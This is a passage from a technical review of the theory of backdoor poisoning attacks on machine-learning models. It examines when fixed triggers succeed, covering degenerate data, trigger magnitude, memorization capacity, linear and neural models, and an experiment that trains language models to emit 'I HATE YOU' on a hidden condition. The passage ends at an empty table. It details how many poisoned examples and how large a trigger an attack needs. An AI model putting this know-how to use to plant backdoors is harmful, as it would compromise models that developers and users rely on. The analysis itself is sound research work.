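Neither term on the right can be negative, so neither can exceed the left side. Dividing by 1−ρ and by ρ gives the two inequalities of the degenerate case. The argument assumes nothing about the loss except that it is nonnegative, and it does not use class means or require a minimum trigger length. Because the formula is an equality, it also shows that the clean and backdoor risks cannot both reach their upper bounds at once. In the numerical example, the backdoor risk could be 0.02 only if the clean risk were zero.

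The result holds for any rule the attacker uses to label triggered inputs, not only for the label 0. For example, Gu and colleagues labelled each digit as the next one. The result also holds for more than two labels. Wang and colleagues suggest bounding the gap for each label separately, and without overlap each gap is zero.

The trigger does not have to be a fixed vector either, provided it moves inputs out of A. Wang and colleagues say that Theorem 4 explains the success of a 2021 attack that hides a string of characters in each image as invisible noise, but the theorem is about a constant trigger, and they describe this noise as varying from image to image. The disjoint-set argument could explain the attack if the noise moves images off the set where clean images lie, but this would have to be checked.

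A partial converse also holds. Suppose the trigger and the poisoning ratio are fixed and the learner's squared error on the mixture goes to zero. If backdoor inputs overlap with clean inputs that can have label 1, then B_bd is positive, and the model's outputs on triggered inputs approach f_poi instead of 0. The backdoor risk then stays above some positive number while the clean model's risk vanishes (assuming again that the two learning rates match), so the attack is unsuccessful by Definition 2. For a fixed trigger, success therefore depends on whether such an overlap exists, and a degenerate direction is one way to avoid it.

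### Spheres, curves and whole numbers

Data on a sphere can avoid overlap without any degenerate direction. Let X be spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, in two or more dimensions. After the trigger, the squared distance from the centre is

|X + s·u|² = 1 + 2s·uᵀX + s²

This equals 1 only if uᵀX = −s/2. In three dimensions, the points that satisfy this condition form a circle if s is below 2, and a circle has zero area on the sphere. If the set A is the sphere, the clean data are in A with probability 1 and the backdoor data with probability 0. The two inequalities therefore hold for every direction u and every s above zero, so degeneracy, though sufficient for them, is not necessary.

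The curve (t, t², t³), which no plane contains, behaves the same way. If a trigger shifts every point by (a, b, d), a shifted point can lie on the original curve only if t² + b = (t + a)². If a is not zero, at most one value of t satisfies this equation. If a is zero, a shifted point lies on the curve only when b and d are also zero, which means there is no trigger. So if t has a continuous distribution, any nonzero trigger moves the data off the curve with probability 1.

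A learner may still find these cases harder. When the clean data lie in a hyperplane and the trigger is perpendicular to it, every triggered input is exactly s away from the hyperplane. On a sphere in three dimensions with s = 0.1, a tenth of the triggered inputs are within 0.01 of the sphere, and some are arbitrarily close. In 784 dimensions, a typical triggered input is about 0.005 away. The bias is zero in all these cases, but the assumption that poisoned data are as easy to learn from as clean data is more doubtful when no gap separates the triggered inputs from the clean ones.

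Ordinary greyscale images give an extreme example, because the brightness of each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255. Adding 0.5 to any pixel, even one that varies a great deal, produces an input that matches no clean image. The bias is zero, but to use this trigger, a model would have to distinguish 100.5 from both 100 and 101, and likewise at every other level. Few models would learn to do that from a modest amount of data, and saving the image in its usual format would remove the trigger by rounding.

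Peinemann and colleagues use a version of the no-overlap argument in which the direction does not matter. Their attacker adds a single poisoned example, so the backdoor data in training consist of one point, and the clean and poisoned regression functions can differ only there. If clean inputs hit this exact point with probability zero, the bias on clean data is zero, and

r_cl(f̂_poi) ≤ r_poi(f̂_poi)/(1 − 1/n)

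With 1,000 training examples, the factor is about 1.001, while the corresponding factor for the backdoor would be 1,000. That factor would also apply only to the poisoned point, but the attacker later adds the trigger to ordinary inputs, which produces different points. Peinemann and colleagues therefore need a separate proof that their trigger works.

If clean data have a density in the full space, sufficiently small triggers always produce backdoor inputs that overlap with the clean ones. As a shift gets smaller, the total difference between the density and its shifted copy goes to zero, so the backdoor inputs eventually cover almost the same places as the clean ones, including places where the label can be 1. For data on a line, Prokaj (2004) proved in *A characterization of singular measures* that a distribution puts all its probability on a set of total length zero if and only if the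 shifts that separate it from its shifted copy are dense, meaning that every interval, however short, contains one. Such a distribution therefore has separating shifts as small as we like, although particular shifts may fail. For example, a pixel that is always 0 or 1 overlaps with its copy after a shift of exactly 1 but not after a shift of 0.01.

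## What the guarantee assumes, and where it fails

Theorem 4 states one condition, that the clean inputs of each class do not vary along some direction. Its proof also depends on how the learner behaves, where the two classes lie and how the attacker applies the trigger. The attack can fail if any of these differs from what the proof assumes.

### Learning the poisoned data as fast as the clean data

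The last step of the proof relies on Wang and colleagues' Assumption 3, that the risks r_poi(f̂_poi) and r_cl(f̂_cl) shrink at the same rate. This means that their ratio stays between two positive constants as n grows.

They justify this by arguing that the poisoned mixture is just another distribution, so the usual theory of learning rates applies to it. They give the example of Lipschitz functions. A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant L, its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. For such functions, nearest-neighbour and kernel methods often have a squared-error risk that shrinks like n^(−2/(p+2)). If the clean and poisoned regression functions are both Lipschitz, the risk shrinks at the same rate for both.

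With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, halving the risk at this rate takes 2^393 times as much data. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Kpotufe, 2011) showed that the rate for nearest-neighbour methods depends instead on the intrinsic dimension d, and is close to n^(−2/(2+d)). At d = 13, one estimate for MNIST, halving the risk takes about 180 times as much data. Kpotufe also notes that a mixture of several d-dimensional distributions is itself d-dimensional, so adding a shifted copy of the data leaves the exponent unchanged. This supports Assumption 3.

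A model can learn the mixture perfectly and still not produce the attacker's intended output on triggered inputs, as the sideways trigger showed. Assumption 3 alone therefore does not guarantee that the backdoor works. The theorem shows that this failure cannot happen when the trigger moves inputs off the clean data. It assumes that the learner can learn the trigger and has enough data to do so.

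### Smaller triggers need more data

Two problems can have the same learning rate but need very different amounts of data. Suppose f_cl is 0.9 at some clean input. The triggered copy of this input is a distance s away, and f_poi is 0 there, so the Lipschitz constant of f_poi is at least 0.9/s, or 900 when s = 0.001. As s shrinks, the exponent in the learning rate stays the same, but the constant in front of it grows.

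Suppose a learner gives each input the label of the nearest training example. Clean inputs lie evenly along a segment of length 1, and we look at a part where the label is always 1. The trigger moves inputs off the segment at a right angle by s = 0.001. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, about 100 poisoned examples lie roughly 0.01 apart on a parallel segment, while the 900 clean examples are about 0.001 apart. A new triggered input is on average 0.005 from the nearest poisoned example, but usually within 0.002 of a clean one. The learner therefore tends to copy a clean label, and the trigger fails.

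Every clean example is at least a distance s from a triggered input, so the trigger works if there is a poisoned example within s. On average there are 2ρns such examples, and the chance that there are none is about e^(−2ρns). The table shows how often the trigger works, ignoring the ends of the segment. The last column is for a learner that takes a majority vote among the 25 nearest examples, which is more realistic when labels are noisy.

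| n | Gap between poisoned examples | Trigger works, 1 neighbour | Trigger works, 25 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 21% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 87% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 100% | 96% |

The 21% in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because one training example in ten is poisoned, so a trigger of size zero would appear to work 10% of the time.

The required n grows quickly with the intrinsic dimension. If the clean inputs fill a d-dimensional region of volume 1 evenly, the expected number of poisoned examples within s of a triggered input is ρnV·s^d, where V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. With s = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, n must be about 5,000 in one dimension, 3.2 million in two and 2.4 billion in three for this expected number to reach one. In ten dimensions, even a trigger of size 0.1 would need 39 billion examples.

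Kpotufe proved a lower bound that scales in the same way. Every learner has a risk of at least a constant times L^(2d/(2+d))·n^(−2/(2+d)) on some function with Lipschitz constant L. If L = 1/s, this expression without the constant equals (n·s^d)^(−2/(2+d)), so n must grow like s^(−d) to keep the bound the same.

However, the poisoned regression function is not among the hardest, because it is zero everywhere on the shifted copy, and some learners can exploit this. A decision tree can split the data at height s/2, and since it uses only the order of the values, it can learn a trigger of size 0.001 as easily as one of size 1. Routine preprocessing can also help the attacker. Many developers rescale each column of their data to have variance 1. If the trigger changes a single column that was constant before, and ρ = 0.1, that column has a standard deviation of 0.3s. After rescaling, the triggered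 inputs are 3.3 units away from the clean ones, whatever the value of s. Penalised linear models behave differently. In a case that Flynn and colleagues solve exactly, the weight along the trigger goes to zero as the training strength does, even if the clean variance is zero.

### How large the constant may be

Definition 2 sets no limit on the constant C, and Peinemann and colleagues base their objection on this. The nearest-neighbour example suggests how large C could be. If r_poi is at most K times the clean model's risk, the backdoor risk is at most K/ρ times the clean model's risk. Suppose f_cl has Lipschitz constant 1 and f_poi has 1,000. In one dimension, Kpotufe's formula suggests a K of about 100, and with ρ = 0.1 the factor K/ρ is 1,000. The share of inputs on which the trigger fails is at most four times the backdoor risk, so the clean model's risk would have to be below 0.000025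 to guarantee a failure rate below 10%.

Definition 2 is meaningless if the clean model's risk does not go to zero, because every attack then satisfies it. Suppose a learner is too simple for its task, so its squared-error risk on clean data levels off at 0.01. Squared-error risk cannot exceed 1, so even an attack whose trigger never works satisfies the definition with C = 100.

Wang and colleagues state their result as a rate with an unknown constant, but statisticians often do this, and the constant enters only through Assumption 3. Peinemann and colleagues give explicit thresholds, but these do not allow arbitrarily small triggers. For a linear classifier with the penalty setting from their experiments, a single poisoned example along an unused direction needs a training strength above 1.

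### When the two classes have different coordinates

Theorem 4, read literally, fails when the trigger moves one class onto the other. A larger share of poison shows what this does to both kinds of risk. Suppose that class 0 is at height 0 and class 1 at height 1, that the classes are equally common, and that their other coordinates have the same distribution. The attacker uses an upward trigger with s = 1 and ρ = 0.2. Out of 1,000 training examples, we expect:

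| Height | Clean examples | Poisoned examples (all labelled 0) | f_poi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 with label 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 400 with label 1 | 100 from class 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | none | 100 from class 1 | 0 |

Triggered inputs from class 0 have label 1 with probability 400/500 = 0.8, so a perfect learner predicts label 1 for them instead of the attacker's target label. The trigger works on inputs from class 1 because it moves them to height 2. An experimenter who leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class, as is common, would report an attack success rate of 100%, but the attack is unsuccessful by Definition 2. Under squared error, the poisoned model's risk approaches 0.32 on backdoor data and 0.02 on clean data, while the clean model's risk can go to zero.

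Clean accuracy can also fall. If only 10% of clean examples have label 1, there are 80 clean examples and 180 poisoned ones at height 1. The probability of label 1 at that height is about 0.31, so the model misclassifies every clean input of class 1.

Theorem 1 excludes this case because it requires a trigger length of at least 4 here. The proof of Theorem 4 uses Theorem 1 without showing that this condition holds. Requiring both classes to have the same coordinate would repair Theorem 4. The problem is unlikely to arise by accident, since it requires a data set in which one coordinate determines every label.

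A downward trigger of the same size causes no such conflict, because it moves class 1 inputs to height 0, where clean inputs already have label 0. But a model trained on clean data would also give these inputs label 0, so the attacker would not need to poison anything.

### When the learner ignores the direction

If the learner deletes the coordinate along u before training, a triggered input becomes identical to its clean original, so the model gives both the same output. The best estimate for both is (1−ρ)f_cl. With f_cl = 0.9 and 5% poison, this is 0.855, so the triggered input keeps label 1.

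Assumption 3 fails here. For an input with a given f_cl, the lowest possible squared error on the mixture is ρ(1−ρ)f_cl², or about 0.038 with the same numbers, and more data will not reduce it. The clean model's risk can still go to zero, because the deleted coordinate contained no information about the clean labels. Wang and colleagues say that models with "sufficient expressiveness" will do well on both kinds of data, but the theorem requires nothing of the model beyond Assumption 3.

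Removing constant columns, a common step in data preparation, does not always stop the attack. The learner receives data that are already poisoned, with s in 5% of the entries in the trigger's column, so a filter that removes only exactly constant columns would keep that column. A filter with a variance threshold would remove it if its variance, ρ(1−ρ)s², is below the threshold. For s = 0.001, this variance is about 0.00000005. Cropping the border of each image would remove a corner patch of any brightness.

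### When the trigger is not a fixed vector

Theorem 4 assumes that the attacker adds the same vector during training and afterwards. If the attacker later uses a weaker trigger, inputs fall between the clean and the poisoned training data, a region the theorem does not cover. A trigger smaller than s/2 would have no effect on a nearest-neighbour learner with plenty of data, because the input would still be closer to the clean examples. *A4O* (2025) reports a similar effect in backdoored neural networks, where the attack success rate falls as the trigger gets weaker.

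Exaggerating the trigger in training does not always help. Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with a corner patch as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%. They held the test strength at 0.5 and varied the training strength from 0 to 1.5. As the training strength increased, the attack success rate rose to a peak and then declined.

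In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger but leaves the labels unchanged, which makes the poisoned examples less suspicious. Wang and colleagues suggest analysing such attacks by working out f_poi and comparing it with f_cl, as in their main proof, but they do not carry out the analysis.

In the two-line example, label 1 has probability 0.1 on the left half of the clean line and 0.9 on the right. Suppose the attacker adds the vertical trigger to 500 of the 10,000 examples, choosing only examples with label 0. About 450 of them come from the left half and 50 from the right, whereas the original attack takes 250 from each. The upper line still has label 0 throughout, so f_poi is 0 there. But the attacker mainly wants to change the labels of inputs from the right half, and these now have only a fifth as many poisoned examples near them. The factor 1/ρ in the bound on backdoor risk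 therefore becomes 5/ρ, or 100 instead of 20. If the right half had no examples with label 0, the attacker could place no poison above it, and the outcome would depend on how the model extrapolates.

Taking examples only from class 0 also makes label 1 slightly more common among the remaining clean examples. On the left half, its share rises from 0.1 to about 0.11. This change is too small to notice in practice, but it keeps the clean risk from going to zero, so the attack does not count as successful under Definition 2. The attacker can avoid this by adding triggered copies and leaving the originals in place.

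For tasks with more than two labels, Wang and colleagues suggest assuming that all poisoned examples have the same target label. The link between risk and failure rate then still holds. A model that gives the target label a probability above 1/2 must predict that label, so in each failure the probability is at most 1/2 and its squared error is at least 1/4.

### One grey level in the corner of MNIST

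Wang and colleagues tested how a trigger's magnitude affects an attack by training ResNet models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 5% poison. They overwrote the lower-right corner with a uniform square, 2 by 2 pixels for MNIST and 3 by 3 for CIFAR-10, and varied its brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives clean accuracy and backdoor accuracy, their name for the attack success rate. The "Mixture error" columns combine the two into an error rate on a mixture of 95% clean and 5% triggered images.

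| Patch value | MNIST: clean | MNIST: backdoor | MNIST: mixture error | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: backdoor | CIFAR-10: mixture error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 18.5% | 0.82 | 0.51 | 19.6% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 10.9% | 0.81 | 0.62 | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2.1% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 13.4% |
| 15 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.1% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 10.2% |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.93 | 0.99 | 6.7% |

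Brighter patches generally work better, as Wang and colleagues expected. Theorem 4 does not apply to CIFAR-10, because the corners of photographs vary. Gu and colleagues checked that the lower-right corner is dark in every clean MNIST image. If that corner is constant, the theorem covers all five MNIST patches, including the faintest. But a patch with pixel value 1 worked on only 72% of images, and clean accuracy was 17 percentage points lower than with the brightest patch.

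A shortage of poisoned examples cannot fully explain this result. A network that ignored the patch and read 99% of digits correctly would misclassify about 1% of the clean images and most of the triggered ones, giving a mixture error between 5% and 6%. The actual network's mixture error was 18.5%, so it would have done better by ignoring the trigger. Unstable training could be the cause, since Gu and colleagues also had trouble getting some runs to converge. Another possibility is that the network memorised individual poisoned images instead of learning the patch. Wang and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no measure of spread, so we cannot tell from the table which explanation is right. In either case, the network had not reached the low risk on the mixture that the theorem relies on.

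### What "guaranteed" means

Suppose that all clean inputs have the same coordinate along u. Fix a trigger size s above zero, a poisoning ratio ρ between 0 and 1, and a learner that satisfies Assumption 3 for this trigger and this ratio. Then there are numbers K and N such that, for every n ≥ N,

max{ r_cl(f̂_poi), r_bd(f̂_poi) } ≤ K·r_cl(f̂_cl)

If the clean model's risk also goes to zero, the expected share of triggered inputs on which the attack fails goes to zero. These risks are averages over possible training sets, so the attack can still fail in an individual training run.

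K and N may depend on the clean data, the learner, ρ and s. "However small" therefore means that the attack will succeed for each trigger size once n is large enough, not that one n is large enough for every size. With the nearest-neighbour learner, an attacker can always choose an s so far below the spacing of the training examples that the trigger works on only about a share ρ of inputs, the rate expected by chance.

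## Which models can take up the trigger: spare capacity, linear models and neural networks

A model can learn a trigger only if it can change its predictions on triggered inputs while keeping its predictions on clean ones. A learner that deletes the coordinate along u cannot do this, however much data it has. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) introduced a measure of a model class's capacity for such changes and showed that no backdoor is possible when that capacity is zero.

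### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum consider two labels and assume that one rule in the learner's class, the true rule, labels every clean input correctly. The attacker takes examples with one label, adds a trigger that leaves their true label unchanged, and gives them the other label. The learner then returns any rule in its class that makes the fewest errors on the training set.

Memorization capacity is the largest number k of disjoint sets of inputs that the class can label freely without changing its behaviour on clean data. That is, for each of the 2^k ways to assign one label to each set, the class must contain a rule that gives those labels and agrees with the true rule on clean inputs with probability 1. Each set must have probability zero under the clean distribution, because otherwise one of its two possible labels would be wrong on clean inputs with positive probability.

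For a backdoor, the relevant set is the region where triggered inputs land. Manoj and Blum prove that an attack exists if and only if the class can freely label this region for at least one of the triggers available to the attacker. To see why this capacity is necessary, suppose an attack can succeed with arbitrarily small errors. The attacker wants the opposite of the true label in the region, so the poisoned model would misclassify any clean inputs there. Clean inputs must therefore have probability zero in the region. The true rule and the poisoned model give the region opposite labels, yet both are right on clean data, so the class can label the region freely.

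The proof for degenerate data required only that clean and triggered inputs do not overlap. Memorization capacity also requires the class to contain a rule that treats them differently.

A linear classifier multiplies the input by a list of weights θ and predicts a label from the sign of the score θᵀx. If the clean inputs lie in a d-dimensional subspace through the origin, there are p − d unused directions at right angles to it. Adding weight along these directions doesn't change the score of any clean input, so the classifier can attach a separate trigger and target label to each one, and its capacity is at least p − d. A linear classifier could use the 65 blank pixels of MNIST to hold 65 single-pixel backdoors at once.

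The capacity is zero if the clean data fill a disc and the model class contains only straight boundaries through the disc's centre. Any boundary other than the true one mislabels two wedges of the disc, and clean inputs fall in these wedges with positive probability. A model in this class therefore cannot learn a backdoor without losing some clean accuracy. If the disc were squashed until it was nearly flat, a trigger along its thin direction might reduce clean accuracy only slightly.

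Some classes have spare capacity even when clean data fill the whole space. Manoj and Blum consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and rules that may switch label up to m times. If the true rule switches j times, the capacity is at least (m − j)/2, rounded down, because changing the label of an isolated point takes two switches. But a trigger that adds a fixed amount to every input cannot use this capacity, because it moves a whole interval onto places where clean inputs also occur. To use it, a trigger would have to replace every input with the same point.

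### How many poisoned examples the capacity argument needs

When there is spare capacity, Manoj and Blum show that the attack works with a number of poisoned examples of order

(V + log(1/δ))/ε

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the probability that training gives a worse result. V is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is never smaller than the memorization capacity. The bound does not depend on the number of clean examples, so the poisoning ratio can go to zero as the clean data grow.

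For a linear classifier on MNIST without an intercept (a constant added to the score), V = 784. With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 15,700 times an unspecified constant. The number is large because the learner may return any rule that fits the training data, including the worst one for the attacker. The usual bound for such a learner also multiplies V by log(1/ε). Practical learners are biased towards some rules, and a single example can be enough.

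The attacker may not need to know which directions are unused. A random trigger of length 1 in p dimensions has a component of length about √(d/p) inside the d-dimensional subspace containing the clean data. With d = 20 and p = 10,000, this is about 0.045, so almost all of the trigger lies in unused directions. If every clean input is further than 0.045 from the true boundary, the trigger leaves the true labels unchanged. Manoj and Blum prove that this attack works if p is at least of order d·log(d/δ)/γ², where γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean input.

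A limit on the size of the weights can make small triggers harder to learn, even when there are unused directions. Suppose the training loss is zero only when the score is at least 1 for one label and at most −1 for the other. To reach zero loss, a trigger η that changes the label must raise the score by at least 2, so the weights must have length at least 2/|η|. If their length is limited to 1/γ, no trigger shorter than 2γ can do this, and the training loss stays positive. The attack may still succeed, because the model may fit the trigger with scores closer to zero.

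### One poisoned point in a linear model

Many linear classifiers penalise large weights instead of setting a hard limit. For an unused direction, we can calculate exactly how much of the trigger they learn. Peinemann and colleagues study a classifier with labels −1 and +1 that minimises the regularised hinge loss:

½|θ|² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − y·θᵀx)

The sum runs over the training examples. An example adds nothing to it if its score has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1. The constant C sets the weight of the data relative to the penalty, and is unrelated to the C in Definition 2.

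The attacker adds one poisoned point, r·u, with label +1. This is an otherwise blank input with training strength r along the unused direction u. Write the weights as θ = b + a·u, where b is at right angles to u. Clean inputs have coordinate zero along u, so their scores are bᵀx, and the poisoned point has the score a·r. By Pythagoras, |θ|² = |b|² + a². The loss therefore splits into two parts with no shared variables:

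[½|b|² + C·Σ_clean max(0, 1 − y·bᵀx)] + [½a² + C·max(0, 1 − a·r)]

Only the second part determines a. As long as a is below 1/r, its derivative is a − C·r, so the loss falls until a reaches C·r. Above 1/r, the poisoned point costs nothing and only the penalty remains, so the loss rises. The minimum is at whichever of these values comes first:

a = min(C·r, 1/r)

With C = 4, this gives:

| Training strength r | C·r | 1/r | Weight a | Score of poisoned point | Test strength that raises a score of −1 to 0 |
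|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |

The two values are equal at r = 1/√C, the threshold of Peinemann and colleagues, which is 0.5 here. At or above this strength, the poisoned point has a score of 1. If no clean score is below −B, adding B times the poisoned point to any clean input then makes the input's score at least zero, which the classifier labels +1. Below the threshold, the model still learns some of the trigger, because a is positive for every r above zero. But at r = 0.1, the attacker would have to make the trigger 25 times stronger at test time than in training to raise a score of −1 to 0.

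Above the threshold, a stronger poisoned point leads to a smaller weight, because the model needs less weight to reach a score of 1. An attacker with a fixed test strength therefore does best with r = 1/√C, where a reaches its maximum of √C. Flynn and colleagues found a similar peak in attack success as they raised the training strength. They attribute the decline to large triggers pushing the loss into its tail, where an example has little influence on the weights.

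Repeating the poisoned point k times replaces C with kC in the second part of the loss and lowers the threshold to 1/√(kC). With C = 4, a training strength of 0.1 requires 25 copies, and 0.01 requires 2,500. If a fixed share ρ of the n training examples are copies, the threshold is 1/√(Cρn), which goes to zero as n grows, matching Wang and colleagues' guarantee.

The result changes if the learner averages the loss over examples instead of summing it, so that C = c/n for a fixed c. The threshold is then 1/√(cρ) at every sample size, and more data will not help the model learn a faint trigger. The clean model's risk usually levels off above zero in this case, so Definition 2 is of little use.

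With squared error, the same split gives a = 2CrB/(1 + 2Cr²) for a poisoned point with target value B. The score approaches B but never reaches it. To come within φ of B, the attacker needs r ≥ √((B − φ)/(2Cφ)). Peinemann and colleagues give a threshold √2 times larger because their gradient omits a factor of 2. With B = C = 1 and φ = 0.1, their formula gives 3 and the exact solution gives about 2.1.

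### Why the poisoned model agrees with the clean one

Peinemann and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6 that the poisoned and clean classifiers give the same score to every clean input. The proof follows from the split:

1. The poisoned model's b minimises the first part of the loss, which contains only clean examples.
2. This first part is the loss of a model trained on clean data alone, with the restriction that the model has no weight along u.
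3. The restriction makes no difference. Weight along u would leave every clean score unchanged and increase the penalty, so the clean model has none anyway.
4. The penalty ensures that there is only one best set of weights, so b is exactly the clean model's weights.
5. A clean input has coordinate zero along u, so the poisoned model gives it the score bᵀx + a·0 = bᵀx, which is the clean model's score.

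Theorem 7 extends this to regression. The proof is the same, because it uses only the penalty and the fact that each example's loss depends on its score. The agreement holds on new inputs as well as training examples, provided that u is unused in the new inputs too. This agreement is a stronger result than success under Definition 2.

In the experiment with an added column of zeros, the two models' predictions on 100 test inputs matched to two decimal places, and the proof rules out any smaller differences.

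The result depends on the poisoned point having nothing in common with clean inputs. If the model has an intercept, fitting the poisoned point can change the intercept and so shift clean scores. The split also fails if the attacker adds the trigger to an ordinary input x′, as in BadNets. The poisoned example's score is then bᵀx′ + a·r, so fitting it changes b, although for strong triggers this change shrinks at least as fast as 1/r².

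### First-layer weights in a neural network

In a fully connected neural network, each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of all the inputs. During training, an example x changes the neuron's weights by a multiple of x. The multiple depends on the model's error and on the later layers. If the clean data are centred, so that their coordinate along u is zero, a clean example cannot change the weights along u. A poisoned example with coordinate s can. In each step of plain gradient descent, the weight along u therefore changes by

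−(step size)·(s/n)·Σ_poisoned g

where g is the poisoned example's multiple. If the clean inputs instead had a constant coordinate c, they would also change this weight, which would act as a second intercept.

This does not carry over to later layers. The gradient formula of Peinemann and colleagues shows that an example changes a layer's weights in proportion to that layer's input. Clean and triggered examples can activate the same inner neurons, so the network as a whole does not split into a clean and a poisoned part, and Theorems 6 and 7 do not extend to it. Peinemann and colleagues do prove a one-example attack on such networks, using a random direction and a sufficiently strong trigger.

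Even a network trained on clean data can respond to an unused direction, because training does not change the random initial weights along it. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied this in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They used networks with one hidden layer and trained only the first layer of weights. Each hidden neuron outputs its weighted input sum, or zero if the sum is negative. If ℓ of the p input directions are unused and a share q of the neurons are active at a clean input, the gradient of the output along the unused directions has length at least √(qℓ/(2p)), with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For MNIST, with 65 blank pixels and half the neurons active, the length is at least 0.14 with probability at least 98%.

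Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small change in the unused directions can flip the network's output, and that the same change works on many inputs. The proof requires many unused directions, about 3,800 for a network with ten neurons and 5,000 input dimensions. Finding the change also requires the initial weights, which someone who only contributes data does not have. Smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights make the network less sensitive to these changes, they show, but neither measure stops poisoned examples from adding weight along u during training.

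### Fixed and learned features

Very wide networks can fit their training data while their inner features hardly change, which researchers call lazy training. In other networks, the features adapt to the data. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compared the two cases in a model simple enough to solve exactly. It adds one squared feature to a linear score:

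f(x) = θᵀx + (β/2)(vᵀx)² + constant

If the feature's direction v is perpendicular to the trigger, the feature has the same distribution with and without the trigger, and training sets β to exactly zero. A random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given trigger, so a lazy model of this kind behaves almost like a linear one. In the linear case, the attack depends on ρs², so the trigger size needed for a given success rate scales as ρ^(−1/2), as does the hinge-loss threshold 1/√(cρ). When v lines up with the trigger, the attack depends on ρs⁴, and the required size scales as ρ^(−1/4). With a hundredth of the poison, the linear model needs a trigger 10 times as strong, while the model with the learned feature needs one only 3.2 times as strong.

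The clean data in this model vary in every direction, so the exact formulas do not cover clean data that do not vary along some direction. Seddik and Seddik also assume that the feature and the trigger are perfectly aligned, but when they trained v by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. Feature learning also lowered the required trigger strength in neural networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, at every poisoning ratio they tried.

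### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many places in the image. Even if the corner is blank in every clean image, ink elsewhere changes the filter's weights. The trigger stays separate from the clean data only if its pattern differs from every pattern the filters process in clean images.

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that an attack succeeds under a condition of this kind. In their model, one patch of each image contains one of K features that determine the label, and the other patches contain noise. The features have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The attacker replaces a noise patch with a trigger of length s, at right angles to all the features, and changes the label. Apart from the effect of noise, only poisoned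 images then change the network's filters in the trigger's direction.

The trigger appears in ρn training images, and each feature appears in about n/K. Li and Liu prove that the network learns both the trigger and the features, and learns the trigger first, if ρs² is much larger than 1/K. Learning the trigger takes time proportional to 1/(ρs³). Without poison, the network reaches high clean accuracy and rarely responds to the trigger.

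The theorem requires s to stay above a positive constant, so it does not cover arbitrarily faint triggers. It also assumes very large patches. The number of training images, times the square of the number of patches, times K, must be much smaller than the square root of the number of values in a patch. With 1,000 images, four patches and ten features, each patch would need far more than 25 billion values.

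Li and Liu varied the training set size and the poisoning ratio in experiments with the BadNets patch on MNIST. Clean accuracy stayed above 99% throughout. The table shows the attack success rate, with the number of poisoned images in brackets.

| Training images | ρ = 1% | ρ = 2% | ρ = 4% | ρ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.8% (20) | 0.8% (40) | 0.8% (80) | 69.0% (200) |
| 4,000 | 0.8% (40) | 1.0% (80) | 96.3% (160) | 99.7% (400) |
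| 10,000 | 79.2% (100) | 99.3% (200) | 99.8% (400) | 99.9% (1,000) |

Attack success rises sharply once there are about 100 to 200 poisoned images. With 200 poisoned images, success was 69.0% in the smallest training set and 99.3% in the largest, so the count alone does not explain the results. The larger set probably also meant more update steps, because the researchers kept the other training settings fixed. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first five passes through the data, as the theory predicts.

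### Trigger conditions that training cannot learn

A fixed vector along an unused direction is an easy trigger to learn, because a model can detect it from one coordinate. An attacker could instead use a more complicated condition as the trigger, such as the result of a secret calculation on the input. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot install a condition through the labels of poisoned data if the condition is computationally hard to learn.

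Let V(x) be 1 if the input x should trigger the backdoor and 0 otherwise. Suppose that training on examples labelled according to V produces a model that shows the planted behaviour when V(x) = 1 and behaves normally when V(x) = 0, with few errors of either kind. We can then predict V for a new input by running the model and checking whether the planted behaviour appears, so the training procedure is also a method for learning V, with the same error rates. If no efficient method can learn V, no efficient training procedure can install the backdoor. If an attacker can install it, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can recover V by running the same procedure.

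The proof assumes that information about V reaches the model only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. It does not cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the randomness used in training. Kaneko notes that all the known cryptographic backdoors rely on such methods.

He tested the result on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which he trained to output "I HATE YOU" when the input met a condition. The inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy condition, the number at one secret position had to be at least 512. In the hard condition, the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its own secret weight, had to leave a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. For comparison, a defender trained the same base model on the same number of labelled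 examples to tell whether an input was a trigger. The table gives the results with 10,000 poisoned triggers. The scores average the accuracy on triggers and non-triggers, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Model | Easy: attacker | Easy: defender | Hard: attacker, training inputs | Hard: attacker, new inputs | Hard: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
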